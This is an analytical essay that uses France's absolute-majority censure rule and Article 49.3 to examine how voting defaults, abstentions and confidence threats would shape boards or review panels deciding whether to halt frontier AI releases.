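# Who must be outvoted to stop an AI deployment: France's absolute-majority censure rule as a model for release decisions

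## Why the default matters in a vote to stop something

Companies that build the most capable AI models must repeatedly decide whether to release them. One check is to let a group of reviewers or directors vote to stop a release, but any such vote needs a rule for members who do not take part. The French Constitution has a strict rule for votes to dismiss a government. Under Article 49, in the English text of the Constitute Project's *France 1958 (rev. 2008)*, a no-confidence motion passes only if a majority of all members of the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, vote for it, and only votes in favour are counted. A deputy who stays away therefore helps the government as much as one who supports it. Under the same rule, an AI release would go ahead unless a majority of all the reviewers or directors voted to stop it.

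The type of majority required can determine whether a release stops. Suppose a panel of nine reviewers votes on whether to stop the release of a model. Four vote to stop it, two vote to continue, and three do not vote. If the panel decides by simple majority, the release stops, because more members voted to stop than to continue, ignoring non-voters. An absolute majority requires more than half of all members entitled to vote, whether or not they vote. Stopping would then take five votes, so the release continues.

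Nobody changed their mind between the two counts. The reviewers who wanted to stop outnumbered those who wanted to continue by two to one, and under the absolute majority they lost because of three people whose views the tally does not record. (Those three may have been ill, or undecided, or waiting for a test result, or quietly in favour of the release.)

### Who counts, and what happens if nobody wins

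Let H be the number of votes to halt, C the number to continue and A the number of abstentions, where A includes everyone entitled to vote who doesn't, for whatever reason. A simple majority to halt requires H > C, while an absolute majority requires H > (H + C + A)/2, which simplifies to H > C + A. Under an absolute majority, an abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote to continue. On the nine-member panel, 4 votes to halt, 2 to continue and 3 abstentions would be a simple majority to halt but not an absolute one.

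For this purpose, abstention should include absence, even though the word usually implies a deliberate choice. Someone stuck on a train affects the count in the same way as someone who chooses not to vote.

Official bodies define "simple majority" differently. *Majorities*, a glossary entry from Germany's federal returning officer (the Bundeswahlleiterin), defines it as a majority of the votes cast, so abstentions don't count. *In Parliament, which votes require a simple majority*, from Australia's Parliamentary Education Office, defines it as a majority of those present. Under the Australian definition, the result for the nine reviewers depends on where the three non-voters were. If they were in the room, four out of nine is not a majority and the release continues. If they were absent, four out of six is a majority and the release stops. Only the German definition works for a panel whose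 members may vote in writing, since nobody is "present" to be counted, so "simple majority" has the German meaning from here on.

*Liquid Democracy* (2016), a paper on how groups combine yes-or-no opinions, draws much the same distinction. It separates quotas that are a share of the people who vote from absolute quotas, which require a fixed number of supporters however many others abstain. It also notes that real voting rules often combine the two by requiring a minimum turnout and then a sufficient share of the votes cast. A panel that required six of its nine members to vote, and then a simple majority among them, would only just stop the release in the example.

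A voting rule sets a default as well as the number of votes needed to win. The default is what happens if nobody gathers enough votes to change it. *Safe Voting* (2020), a formal study of votes in which some voters are missing and others are fake, considers a single proposal against the status quo, which is the default and stays in place if the vote is tied. For a release, the default can be either to proceed or to wait. Under a halting rule, the release goes ahead, or continues, unless enough people vote to stop it. Under an approval rule, the release waits until enough people, or particular named people, vote yes.

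It is tempting to treat "halting rule" and "absolute majority" as one idea, because the French procedure joins them. They come apart. Here is the same panel, with four members against the release, two in favour and three missing, under each combination:

| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halting rule, simple majority | More to stop than to continue | Release stops |
| Halting rule, absolute majority | Five to stop | Release goes ahead |
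| Approval rule, simple majority | More for release than against | Release waits |
| Approval rule, absolute majority | Five for release | Release waits |

The release goes ahead only under the French combination, partly because more of the votes cast are against release than for it. If all nine members stay silent, however, a motion fails under both simple and absolute majority, because zero votes in favor is neither more than the zero against nor more than half of nine. The outcome then depends only on the default. The release goes ahead under either halting rule and waits under either approval rule.

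### What a release decision is

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power. Lawmakers have tended to prefer numerical thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk".

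Numbers like these are easy to check but become outdated. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that have to comply with the AI Act, assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the European threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, most of them well behind the frontier. California's legislators anticipated a similar problem and required a yearly review of their definition, starting by January 2027. For a review panel, the definition determines which releases come to a vote.

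A release decision is a decision to make a model available outside the company, widen its use inside, or keep it running. A single model can be subject to all three.

First release makes the model available to people outside the company. The California act defines "deploy" in roughly this way, but it excludes access for outsiders who are mainly developing or evaluating the model, so a company can give a model to external testers without deploying it. The largest developers already face the choice of whether to release. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns in September 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

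**Wider internal use**, when the company's own staff and systems start to use the model more heavily, often comes before the "first release". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first. It adds that outsiders know far less about these internal decisions than about public releases, and cites researchers who suspect that internal governance for them may be largely absent. If that suspicion is right, some companies already have the most extreme form of a halting rule for internal use, where use spreads by default and nobody in particular holds a vote to stop it. The California act requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and to regularly send the state summaries of any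 assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does not specify who should vote or what should happen if nobody does.

After a model is deployed, new evidence may turn up or a safeguard may fail, and the company has to decide whether to leave the model running. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk assessment as a loop in which developers reassess a model after adding safeguards and, if the risk is still unacceptable, add more safeguards, halt the deployment or recall the model.

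Even under the same rule, silence has different consequences at first release than it does once a deployment is running. Under the halting rule, a panel that stays silent at first release allows something new into the world, whereas a panel that stays silent about a running deployment leaves everything as it was. A company that adopts a halting rule "because it respects the status quo" is therefore right about running deployments, but at first release it has redefined the status quo as whatever management planned to do next.

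The approval rule has the opposite difficulty. At first release, withholding approval leaves things as they are. Applied to a running deployment, the rule would shut down a service that people use because a panel failed to meet, so it makes sense there only if each approval has an expiry date. Companies that sign the European code accept something close to an approval default. They commit to proceed with development, market release or use only if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The commitment doesn't specify a number of votes. For their most capable models, signatories must also send the European AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. This gives them a regular occasion to reconsider whether the risks are acceptable, though the reporting duty does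 not by itself make an old approval lapse.

### From deputies to reviewers

A censure motion is a motion by which a parliament dismisses the government. To use the French rule for AI releases, someone has to say who plays which part. The natural casting is this:

| In the National Assembly | In a release decision | What the link assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The government | The release plan that management has adopted | A plan deserves the protection that a sitting government gets |
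| The deputies | The reviewers or directors | They are a fixed group with equal votes, free to oppose management |
| The censure motion | The vote to halt | Everyone knows what a successful vote would stop |
| A deputy who does not vote | A reviewer or director who does not vote | Silence is an acceptable reason to go ahead |

Only the arithmetic carries over from politicians to engineers without further assumptions, since five is more than half of nine in either group. Everything in the right-hand column is an assumption, and some of these look much weaker than others.

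A government is already in office when the deputies vote, and if it falls, someone still has to run the country. A release plan may be only a document that management recently adopted. There could be good reasons to protect the plan anyway, such as months of careful work or customers who have built their own plans around the date, but these need to be stated case by case and don't follow from the comparison with a government. The comparison fits better when a deployment is already running, because a halt would interrupt something already under way.

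The deputies are harder to match to people in a company. A company's internal reviewers work for the managers whose plan is up for a vote, whereas deputies don't work for the government. Board directors are more independent of management, but they probably know less about the tests. Equal votes are also odd on a panel of specialists. If only one of nine reviewers understands the biological-weapons results, and that reviewer votes to stop, the vote still counts as just one of nine.

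Everyone voting on a censure motion knows that it will dismiss the government if it passes. A motion to "stop the release" is less clear, because it could mean a week's delay, a smaller group of users or a permanent withdrawal, and reviewers who would vote for a delay might not vote for a withdrawal. Unless the motion specifies which one it proposes, some reviewers will abstain because they do not know what they would be voting for. Under an absolute-majority rule, each of those abstentions has the same effect as a vote against stopping the release.

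A deputy who stays away from a censure vote usually knows that the absence helps the government, but a reviewer may not vote because the test results arrived the evening before. Under the French rule, a missing vote helps the release whatever its cause, which gives managers in a hurry some reason to send the results late. Deadlines can have the same effect without any bad faith.

Under the French default, a release would go ahead, or continue, unless more than half of everyone entitled to vote opposed it. Whether a company can use this default for its release decisions is a separate question from whether it suits internal safety sign-offs, and the answers could well differ. A safety sign-off is a recorded statement by a responsible specialist or body that they have assessed a risk and found it acceptable. A vote adds up opinions about what to do, and a group can often still decide when a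 few are missing. But a sign-off is the evidence that somebody did the assessment, so a company that treats a missing signature as consent may release a model with a risk that nobody has assessed.

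## How a French censure vote is counted

The French rule covers more than the size of the majority. Before a vote, a government's opponents must collect signatures, which affects who can bring a motion, and then wait, which affects who has time to prepare for it.

### From signatures to the vote

At least one tenth of the members of the National Assembly must sign a censure motion, or 58 deputies when no seat is vacant. According to the Assemblée nationale's guide *La mise en cause de la responsabilité du Gouvernement*, nobody can add or withdraw a signature once the motion is filed, and the official record of the debates lists the signatories. A deputy may sign no more than three motions in an ordinary session, which runs from October to June, and one in an extraordinary session. This limit is meant to prevent repeated motions. It doesn't cover motions filed in response to the government's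 use of Article 49.3, which lets a bill pass without a vote unless the Assembly censures the government.

A large party can spread its signatures over several motions. In October 2025 the far-right Rassemblement national and its ally, the Union des droites pour la République, had 139 deputies, but their motion against Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu carried exactly 58 signatures. At that rate, 139 deputies with three signatures each could file seven motions in one session. The green group, which had 38 deputies in October 2025, is too small to file a motion alone. It relied on support from the left-wing party La France insoumise to bring one in July 2026, accusing the government of inaction on climate. The motion won 132 of the 289 votes it needed, according to LCP's *Canicule* (2026).

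The vote cannot take place until 48 hours after the motion is filed. According to vie-publique.fr's *La motion de censure*, the delay gives the government time to win over undecided deputies and lets deputies decide calmly. A release panel that copied this delay would have to decide whether the release may go ahead in the meantime, a question that barely arises in France because the government is already in office. The debate must take place by the third sitting day after the 48 hours expire, so nobody can keep a motion off the agenda indefinitely.

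Then the deputies vote, or rather some of them do. On 16 October 2025 the president of the Assembly, Yaël Braun-Pivet, reminded the chamber that only deputies in favour of the motion take part. They had thirty minutes to vote in the rooms next door. They could not vote against, and they could not record an abstention. As the journal Revue Politique et Parlementaire points out, neither is possible on a censure motion, so the published analysis names only the deputies who voted for it. (A deputy who supports the motion but is too ill to attend may have a way out. Article 27, in WIPO's *Constitution of October 4, 1958*, requires members to vote in person but allows for proxies in exceptional cases.)

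Braun-Pivet announced that the motion had received 271 of the 289 votes it needed. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du jeudi 16 octobre 2025* (2025), she concluded that it "n'est pas adoptée" (is not adopted). She did not say that the Assembly had rejected it, and on the recorded votes it hadn't, since nobody had voted against. People outside the chamber often overlook this distinction. The vote-tracking site Datan (2022), for example, labels a failed motion of October 2022 as rejected, although its own tally shows that all 218 votes cast were in favour.

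The two words have the same legal effect, because the government stays in office either way. But "rejected" suggests that more than half the Assembly backed the government. Only votes for censure are counted, so the result cannot show whether the deputies who did not vote supported the government.

Politicians on opposite sides of censure motions have interpreted a missing vote as a decision. In January 2024, left-wing deputies filed a motion against Gabriel Attal's government and declared in its text that only those who voted for censure would be in opposition (Assemblée nationale, 2024). Two years later, when he faced another motion, Lecornu told deputies that democracy obliges everyone to own their choices, including the choice not to choose.

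### Why the number needed moves

Article 49 requires a censure motion to win a majority of the "membres composant l'Assemblée" (the members who make up the Assembly), according to the French text in Panthéon-Sorbonne's *La responsabilité politique du gouvernement*. The article does not contain the number 289. Vacant seats do not count towards the total, so if N seats are filled, a motion needs more than N/2 votes.

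The Constitution caps the Assembly at 577 deputies. In October 2025 every seat was filled, so censure required 289 votes, the smallest number above half of 577. A single vacancy would not have changed the requirement, because more than half of 576 is also 289. In January 2026 the requirement was 288, which implies two or three vacancies. In March 2023 it was 287, so the Assembly must have had four or five.

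A vacant seat therefore reduces N, while an absent deputy does not, and every two vacancies lower the number of votes required by one. On a panel of nine reviewers, five votes are needed to stop a release even if two members are on holiday. If those two have resigned and nobody has replaced them, four votes are enough. A company that adopted the French rule would need to specify when a seat becomes vacant, and it should probably not leave that decision to the managers whose release is under review.

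### When the government asks for the vote

A confidence vote under the first paragraph of Article 49 is counted differently from a censure motion. After discussion in cabinet, the prime minister can ask the Assembly for its confidence in the government's programme or in a statement of general policy. Deputies can vote for or against, and according to the Assembly's guide the outcome depends on an "absolute majority of votes cast", which is a simple majority in the sense used here. A government that loses must resign, as it must after a successful censure motion.

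François Bayrou lost office this way on 8 September 2025, when the Assembly refused him confidence by 364 votes to 194. Before the vote, L'Echo du Mardi's *Les votes de confiance sous la Ve République* called his request a risky bet, since the coalition parties had only 220 of the 577 deputies. At least 26 of those deputies did not vote for him. On a censure motion, they would have stayed away along with his loyal supporters, and the record would not have distinguished the two groups.

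Bayrou would also have lost a censure vote if the same deputies had opposed him, because the 364 who voted against him were well over half of the Assembly. The two counts give different results only when a government's opponents outnumber its supporters but are not a majority of all deputies.

New governments do not have to seek a confidence vote, and a prime minister without an absolute majority has an obvious reason not to. According to the Assembly's guide, the governments of 1988 to 1993, which lacked an absolute majority, did not seek a vote when they took office. Attal did not seek one in January 2024 either, which was one of the grievances behind the motion against him. In effect, the government chooses whether its opponents need a simple majority or an absolute one to defeat it. If management could make the same choice for a release, it would presumably ask for approval when it expected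 to win and otherwise wait for opponents to call a vote to halt the release.

### What the drafters of 1958 wanted to prevent

The rule was a response to the Fourth Republic, which governed France from 1946 to 1958 and went through more than twenty governments. The 1946 constitution already required an absolute majority of deputies to pass a censure motion, and a wait of one full day before the vote, so the instability did not come from a low legal threshold.

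Most governments fell without such a vote. Some resigned because they had won less support than they thought they needed, and others broke up when their ministers disagreed. All deputies took part in a censure vote, including those who opposed the motion or abstained, so even a failed motion could show how few supporters a government had. A prime minister who had legally survived the vote might then conclude that governing was impossible.

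Michel Debré, the justice minister who led much of the drafting in 1958, told the Council of State (the government's legal adviser) that making censure difficult was meant to temper this defect. The new constitution kept the absolute majority, lengthened the wait before the vote to 48 hours and limited the count to votes for the motion. A failed motion therefore no longer embarrassed the government by showing how few deputies had voted for it. General de Gaulle, who was about to put the constitution to a referendum, wanted governments to have the time and the means to govern.

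Debré would have preferred "a clear and constant majority", as he said in the same speech, but he had no way of producing one (de Saint Sernin, 2024, *Les groupes parlementaires sous la XVIe législature*). From 1962, elections usually gave the government a loyal majority, and for decades the censure rule was rarely needed.

This makes it hard to credit the rule with the Fifth Republic's stability. The Fourth Republic had nearly the same threshold and was unstable, while Britain has been stable for long periods without requiring an absolute majority to dismiss a government. Party discipline and the electoral system probably contributed more. The years since 2022 are a better test of the rule because no party or alliance has held an absolute majority in the Assembly, which is closer to the conditions the drafters had in mind.

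### The record

Since 1958 the Assembly has passed two censure motions. The table shows both, with three recent votes that came close.

| Date | Prime minister | Votes for | Votes needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | Georges Pompidou | 280 | 241 | Adopted |
| March 2023 | Élisabeth Borne | 278 | 287 | Nine short |
| December 2024 | Michel Barnier | 331 | 288 | Adopted |
| October 2025 | Sébastien Lecornu | 271 | 289 | 18 short |
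| January 2026 | Sébastien Lecornu | 269 | 288 | 19 short |

(The Assembly was smaller in 1962, hence the lower requirement. The closest miss of all came in June 1992, when a motion against Pierre Bérégovoy's government fell three votes short.)

Deputies filed the motions of 1962 and October 2025 on their own initiative, and the other three in response to a use of Article 49.3. The same threshold applies to both kinds of motion. The March 2023 vote followed Borne's decision to push through a higher retirement age without a vote; its roll call is in the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du lundi 20 mars 2023* (2023). The December 2024 motion passed with 43 votes more than it needed because the left and the far right voted together, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Analyse du scrutin n° 519* (2024). They voted together again in January 2026 but fell short. The Assemblée nationale's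 *Séance du vendredi 23 janvier 2026* (2026) shows that the first part of the budget passed without deputies voting for it, because two motions under Article 49.3 had failed.

Of the 61 motions that deputies had filed on their own initiative and debated by January 2024, one had passed, according to the Assembly's guide. Most of those motions faced a government with a solid majority, and the deputies who filed them knew they would lose, so the ratio doesn't measure how hard the threshold is to reach. The guide describes the censure motion as mainly a way for the opposition to force a solemn debate.

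The record also cannot show how often the rule saved a government that would have lost if both sides had been counted. Only deputies who support a censure motion vote, so even a failed motion has no recorded votes against it. Determining whether more deputies opposed the government than supported it requires working out where those who did not vote stood.

### An instruction not to vote

This is possible for October 2025 because the parties announced their positions. The Socialists had voted against Bayrou in September, but after Lecornu promised to suspend the 2023 pension reform, their leadership decided not to vote for censure. The right-wing party Les Républicains made the same decision. Ara's *Socialists save the French government from censorship* (2025) reported that a few deputies from both parties disobeyed.

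The roll call in the Assemblée nationale's *Séance(s) du jeudi 16 octobre 2025* (2025) shows that only seven of the 69 Socialists voted for the motion, as did only one of the 50 deputies in the Droite républicaine group, to which Les Républicains belong. The motion fell 18 votes short, and 62 Socialists had not voted for it. The Connexion's *French PM survives two votes of no confidence* credited Lecornu's survival to the Socialists who followed the party line.

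Under Article 27 of the Constitution no deputy can have a binding mandate, so the instruction had no legal force. It also required little of the Socialist deputies, who didn't have to vote for Lecornu, defend his budget or even attend. When a speaker from La France insoumise asked during the debate where the Socialists were, deputies from the Rassemblement national called back that they weren't there.

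Under the French rule, a manager who wants a release to go ahead may only need to persuade a few reviewers not to vote. That is a much smaller favour to ask of an employee than agreeing that the model is safe. This seems the most important practical lesson for a release panel.

Marine Le Pen, who leads the Rassemblement national's deputies, raised another danger in the same debate. Deputies were voting on two motions that day, one from La France insoumise and one from her own side, and she warned that a majority might want Lecornu gone but split their votes between them. Her warning was reasonable, but vote splitting doesn't explain the result. Her group voted for both motions, while the left refused to support hers, which won 144 votes. Only two deputies voted for her motion and not the other one. In total, 273 deputies voted for at least one motion, still 16 short of the requirement. If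 her group had also refused to support the other side's motion, neither would have come close to passing. Reviewers who want to stop a release for different reasons could split in the same way, unless they vote on a single motion that leaves the reasons out.

### Stability and its price

The best argument for the rule is that it stops a badly attended sitting from removing a government that most deputies are content to keep. If only the votes cast mattered, the government's supporters would have to be present whenever its opponents might call a vote. Under the French rule, they don't have to be. During the debate of January 2026, a left-wing deputy asked where the prime minister's supporters were, but their absence could not affect the result.

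A high bar also protects against coalitions that agree on nothing except the dismissal. In October 2025 Aurélie Trouvé of La France insoumise urged deputies to censure Lecornu, calling his policies neoliberal, while Éric Ciotti of the Union des droites pour la République voted for the same motion and called those policies socialist. The motion fell 18 votes short, and if it had passed, the two could not have formed a government together.

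But the rule can also keep in office a government that would lose if both sides had to vote. Suppose that Lecornu had faced a confidence vote in October 2025, that the 271 deputies who voted for censure had voted against him, and that the 62 Socialists who had not voted for censure had abstained. Even if all 244 remaining deputies had supported him, he would have lost by 271 to 244. The Socialists might instead have supported him in exchange for the pension concession, since they would have known that abstaining would bring him down, but they would have had to do so openly.

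A committee report of the Assemblée nationale makes a broader complaint, mainly about Article 49.3, that the procedure gives governments the illusion that they need not build a majority around a programme. The October vote fits this complaint only in part. Lecornu did have to bargain, and he gave up a central reform, but in return the Socialists only held back from voting for censure. Three months later he still had no majority for his budget and used Article 49.3 to pass it. In early December 2026, he was prepared to do the same again, according to LCP's *Budget 2027* (2026).

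The rule has not kept prime ministers in office for long either. Lecornu was the fifth to appear before the Assembly since 2022. Of the four before him, only Barnier fell to a censure motion. Bayrou lost a vote he had requested, Borne resigned in the middle of a parliamentary term, and Attal left after an election. The rule makes it difficult to remove a prime minister by censure but doesn't affect the other ways of losing office, much as under the Fourth Republic.

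The centrist group Les Démocrates wants to make censure even harder. Its constitutional bill, on the Assembly's agenda for 10 December 2026, would require a censure motion to name the next prime minister. LCP's *Motion de censure "constructive", rénovation énergétique* reports that the requirement would apply to motions that deputies file on their own initiative but not to those filed in response to Article 49.3. Under such a rule, Trouvé and Ciotti would have had to agree on a replacement for Lecornu before they could remove him.

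## What a successful vote brings down

A censure motion can bring down a bill as well as a government. Under Article 49.3, the prime minister can stake the government's survival on a bill, and deputies can then stop the bill only by dismissing the government. The chief executive of an AI company could similarly tell the board to accept a release or find a new chief executive.

### How a bill passes without a vote

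The prime minister must discuss the move in cabinet before announcing it to the Assembly. Debate on the bill then stops for 24 hours, during which deputies can file a censure motion. The usual rules for a censure motion apply, so a deputy who does not vote helps the bill as well as the government. Unless a motion succeeds, the bill "shall be considered passed", in the Constitute Project's translation.

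The Assemblée nationale's guide sets out the possible results:

| What deputies do | The bill | The government |
|---|---|---|
| File no motion within 24 hours | Passes | Stays |
| File a motion that falls short | Passes | Stays |
| File a motion that wins an absolute majority | Fails | Resigns |

In an ordinary vote, deputies can reject a bill without bringing down the government. Under Article 49.3, they can't, so they vote on whether the government should fall instead of whether they want the bill.

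Suppose that 227 deputies support a bill, 260 oppose it and would welcome a new government, and 90 oppose it but want the government to stay. In an ordinary vote the bill loses by 350 to 227. If the prime minister uses Article 49.3, only the 260 vote for censure, 29 fewer than they need, and the bill passes. The other 90 don't vote for censure because they would dislike the fall of the government more than the bill.

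Under the Fourth Republic, a government could survive the defeat of a bill even when the prime minister had staked the government on it. The political scientist John Huber (1996), in *The Vote of Confidence in Parliamentary Democracies*, explains that a simple majority could defeat such a bill, while removing the government took an absolute majority. The drafters of the 1958 constitution changed this in the government's favour, and opponents have since needed an absolute majority to stop the bill too.

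Until 2008 a prime minister could use Article 49.3 on any bill, as often as they liked, and the governments of 1988 to 1993 used it 39 times. A constitutional revision in July 2008 restricted it to budget bills, social security financing bills and one other bill per session. The restriction has had little effect on minority governments, whose hardest votes are often on budgets. They used the article 23 times between June 2022 and January 2024.

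The revision also left governments some choice over which kind of bill to use. Borne's government put its higher retirement age into a social security financing bill, so the reform did not count as the one other bill allowed that session. If a company let minor updates go ahead under a halting rule but required approval for major releases, its managers would have a similar reason to call a major release a minor update.

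### Resignation and dissolution

When a motion succeeds, the prime minister submits the government's resignation to the president under Article 50, and a new government has to start again on the bill. After Barnier's government fell in December 2024, France entered the new year without a budget, under a temporary law that let the state keep collecting taxes.

Deputies may also lose their own seats, because Article 12 of the French *Constitution* allows the president to dissolve the Assembly after consulting the prime minister and the presidents of both houses. Elections must follow 20 to 40 days later, and the president can't dissolve the Assembly again for a year after those elections.

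In 1962, deputies censured Pompidou's government because they objected to de Gaulle's plan to have voters elect the president directly, which he intended to put to a referendum. The censure removed the government, but the plan still went ahead, and when de Gaulle dissolved the Assembly, the elections produced a majority that supported him.

The deputies who censured Barnier ran no such risk. The president had dissolved the Assembly in June 2024, so he couldn't do so again until the following summer. One of the only two successful motions therefore passed when dissolution was impossible. The timing may be a coincidence, but it makes sense that deputies are more willing to censure a government when doing so can't lead to an early election.

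### Why the threat favours the proposer

Huber built a formal model of how a confidence procedure affects bargaining over a bill. It has four steps:

1. A minister proposes a bill.
2. Each party in the majority proposes the version it wants. If they all propose the same version, parliament adopts it. Otherwise the existing policy remains.
3. The prime minister accepts this result or stakes the government on any other version.
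4. If the prime minister stakes the government, each party accepts the new version or brings the government down, in which case the existing policy remains.

Let x₀ be the existing policy, u(x) the value a party places on policy x, and c the party's loss if the government falls. That loss might come from reduced influence, worse policies under the next government, or fewer seats. The party accepts the prime minister's version, x, if u(x) ≥ u(x₀) − c. The prime minister therefore looks for their favorite version among those every party in the majority would accept.

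A made-up budget shows how much this matters. Suppose the majority is one party that wants to cut spending by €10 billion, while the prime minister wants to cut €40 billion. If the bill fails, there are no cuts. The party's dissatisfaction depends only on how far the cuts are from €10 billion, so no cuts are as bad for it as cuts of €20 billion.

Without a confidence procedure, the party can amend the bill to €10 billion, and the prime minister has to accept that or get nothing. With one, the prime minister can get €20 billion by staking the government on the bill, even if the government's fall would not hurt the party. If the fall would be as bad for the party as missing its target by another €8 billion, the prime minister can get €28 billion. Huber writes that the prime minister extracts the majority's cost of censure "in policy currency".

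The threat works even if the prime minister never makes it, because parties can foresee it and adjust their proposals. They can't easily answer it by threatening censure, because a censure motion removes the government but doesn't enact a different budget, whereas the prime minister's offer contains a specific one.

The prime minister's dread of losing office also has no effect in the model, because the prime minister knows exactly what each party will accept and never asks for more. This is the model's least realistic assumption, as Barnier's fall shows. Real prime ministers have to guess and will sometimes guess wrong, so those who fear losing office will probably leave a margin for error.

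Huber argues that prime ministers use the procedure because parties care about showing voters what they stand for, as well as about policy. If parties cared only about policy, they could propose the version that the prime minister would otherwise impose, and the prime minister would not need a confidence vote. But a party may prefer to oppose a budget in public, let the prime minister force it through and then decline to bring the government down. Using Article 49.3 then suits both sides better than they say in their speeches.

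The power to call elections does not always strengthen the threat. Michael Becher's later paper, *Dissolution Power, Confidence Votes, and Policymaking in Parliamentary Democracies* (2018), presents a model in which a prime minister who can also dissolve parliament sometimes gets a worse bargain. A party that expects to gain seats has less to fear from a defeat that leads to an election. The result does not apply directly to France, where the president holds the power to dissolve parliament.

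Applied to a company, Huber's model implies that the harder managers are to replace, the riskier the release a board will accept to keep them. If the chief executive threatens to leave, directors who would have asked for two more weeks of testing may settle for two days.

### The 2027 budget

On 4 November 2026 the Assembly rejected the revenue part of the 2027 budget by 458 votes to 0. That was more than the 289 votes a censure motion needs when every seat is filled, but the government stayed in office and could still use Article 49.3 to pass a budget.

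The text that deputies rejected was no longer the government's, so the episode does not prove that a French government can impose a text that nobody wants. They had amended the government's text so heavily that groups across the chamber found it incoherent or close to unworkable, as LCP's *Indigeste", "sans cohérence", "contradictoire* (2026) reported. The public accounts minister, David Amiel, told deputies that the amended version would raise the public deficit to 5.9% of GDP, against 5% in the government's version. The left disputed his figures.

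The government's own supporters therefore had good reason to vote against the text, so the result doesn't show how many deputies opposed the original. The original also had many critics, and LCP judged that the government had no chance of passing a budget by an ordinary vote. But the lack of a majority in favour doesn't show that every deputy was against it.

The rejection even helped the government in one respect, because it sent the original text, without the deputies' amendments, to the Senate, where the right and centre have a majority. The same could happen to a release panel if its members attached so many conditions to a plan that none of them could support the result. If rejecting the amended plan revived management's first draft, the panel would have been better off agreeing on a few conditions.

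Prime ministers elsewhere have also used confidence votes to reverse a defeat. In July 1993 the British House of Commons rejected John Major's motion on the Maastricht Treaty because about twenty rebels in his own party voted with the opposition. Major immediately called a confidence vote on the same policy and said he would call an election if he lost. Polls predicted that his party would lose an election heavily, the rebels gave way, and he won the vote by 339 to 299. Huber cites this as an example of how the procedure lets a prime minister have the last word.

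A French government has another way to pass a budget. Under Article 47, if Parliament has not decided within 70 days, the government can bring its bill into force by ordinance, a kind of decree. For social security bills, the limit is 50 days under Article 47-1. Here too, inaction favours the government. But the wording suggests that a final rejection would count as a decision and rule out an ordinance. Lecornu described ordinances as a last resort.

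The first test of Article 49.3 was likely to come on the social security bill, which had fared no better than the budget. Journal du Net's *L'Assemblée nationale rejette massivement le budget de la Sécurité sociale* (2026) described the bill's defeat at first reading in October as almost unanimous. On 26 November, a joint committee of deputies and senators failed to agree on a compromise, according to RTL's *Budget de la Sécurité sociale* (2026), and the bill returned to the Assembly.

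On 7 December LCP expected the government to use Article 49.3 on the first part of the bill the next day, with a censure debate that Friday. La France insoumise had already promised a motion. The Socialists, who had voted for the previous year's social security budget, were taking a harder line less than five months before a presidential election. Huber's model would predict this, since parties gain more from visible opposition when an election is near. The harder line did not mean the Socialists would vote for censure, and Lecornu was still negotiating with them on the evening of the 7th.

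### Naming a successor

Germany and Spain make it harder to dismiss a government without agreeing on what comes next. Under Article 67 of Germany's Basic Law, the Bundestag can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor by a majority of its members. Article 113 of the Spanish constitution requires a censure motion to include a candidate for prime minister, who takes over if an absolute majority supports the motion. This procedure, known as a constructive vote, brought Helmut Kohl to power in 1982 and Pedro Sánchez in 2018.

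The main benefit is that the country isn't left without a government that a majority can accept. The drawback is that a chancellor whom most members want to remove can stay in office because they disagree about the replacement.

France considered a similar rule before it adopted Article 49.3. According to La Grande Conversation's *Vie et mort du 49.3* (2023), Prime Minister Félix Gaillard proposed in January 1958 that if a government staked its survival on a bill, opponents filing a censure motion should have to name the next prime minister. The final constitution left this out. The 2026 bill from Les Démocrates would instead exempt such motions from the naming requirement.

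The exemption seems sensible. Under Gaillard's rule, deputies who only wanted to stop a budget would first have had to agree on a prime minister, and the government could have passed almost anything while its opponents were divided.

A company could adopt a milder version for releases by requiring any motion to halt to include an alternative. That would settle what a halt means, but it could let an unsafe release go ahead if five of nine reviewers wanted to stop it but disagreed about the remedy. A temporary hold should therefore not require an agreed alternative, and the panel could decide on the remedy while the release is paused.

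### The dismissal at OpenAI

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI tried to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. It announced on 17 November that it had dismissed him because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision, which would have been enough under the French rule. The other two were Altman and the board's chair, Greg Brockman.

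Most of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire Altman. Within five days OpenAI announced that he would return as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

The directors voted on a dismissal, not on whether to launch a model. OpenAI's summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety. The case therefore can't show how employees or investors would have reacted if the board had delayed a product. It is also only one case, and the board didn't explain its decision in any detail, which probably made the reaction worse.

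The OpenAI case shows that a board can have enough votes to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. Employees threatened to leave the company, and that threat mattered more than the board's vote count. A French government that loses a censure vote has to resign, and its supporters can't reverse the result by threatening to move to another country.

Naming a successor would not have solved this. OpenAI's board appointed an interim chief executive on the first day and a different one two days later, but either one would have needed the support of employees and investors, who had no vote. By contrast, the Bundestag members who elect a new chancellor are the same people whose votes the chancellor will need.

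A board that can stop a release only by dismissing the chief executive will hesitate to do so, and the chief executive will know that. Suppose seven of nine directors want to delay a release, but only four would still vote for the delay if it meant losing the chief executive. If the chief executive makes the release a matter of confidence, the vote to stop it falls one short of the five needed, and the release goes ahead even though most directors wanted to delay it.

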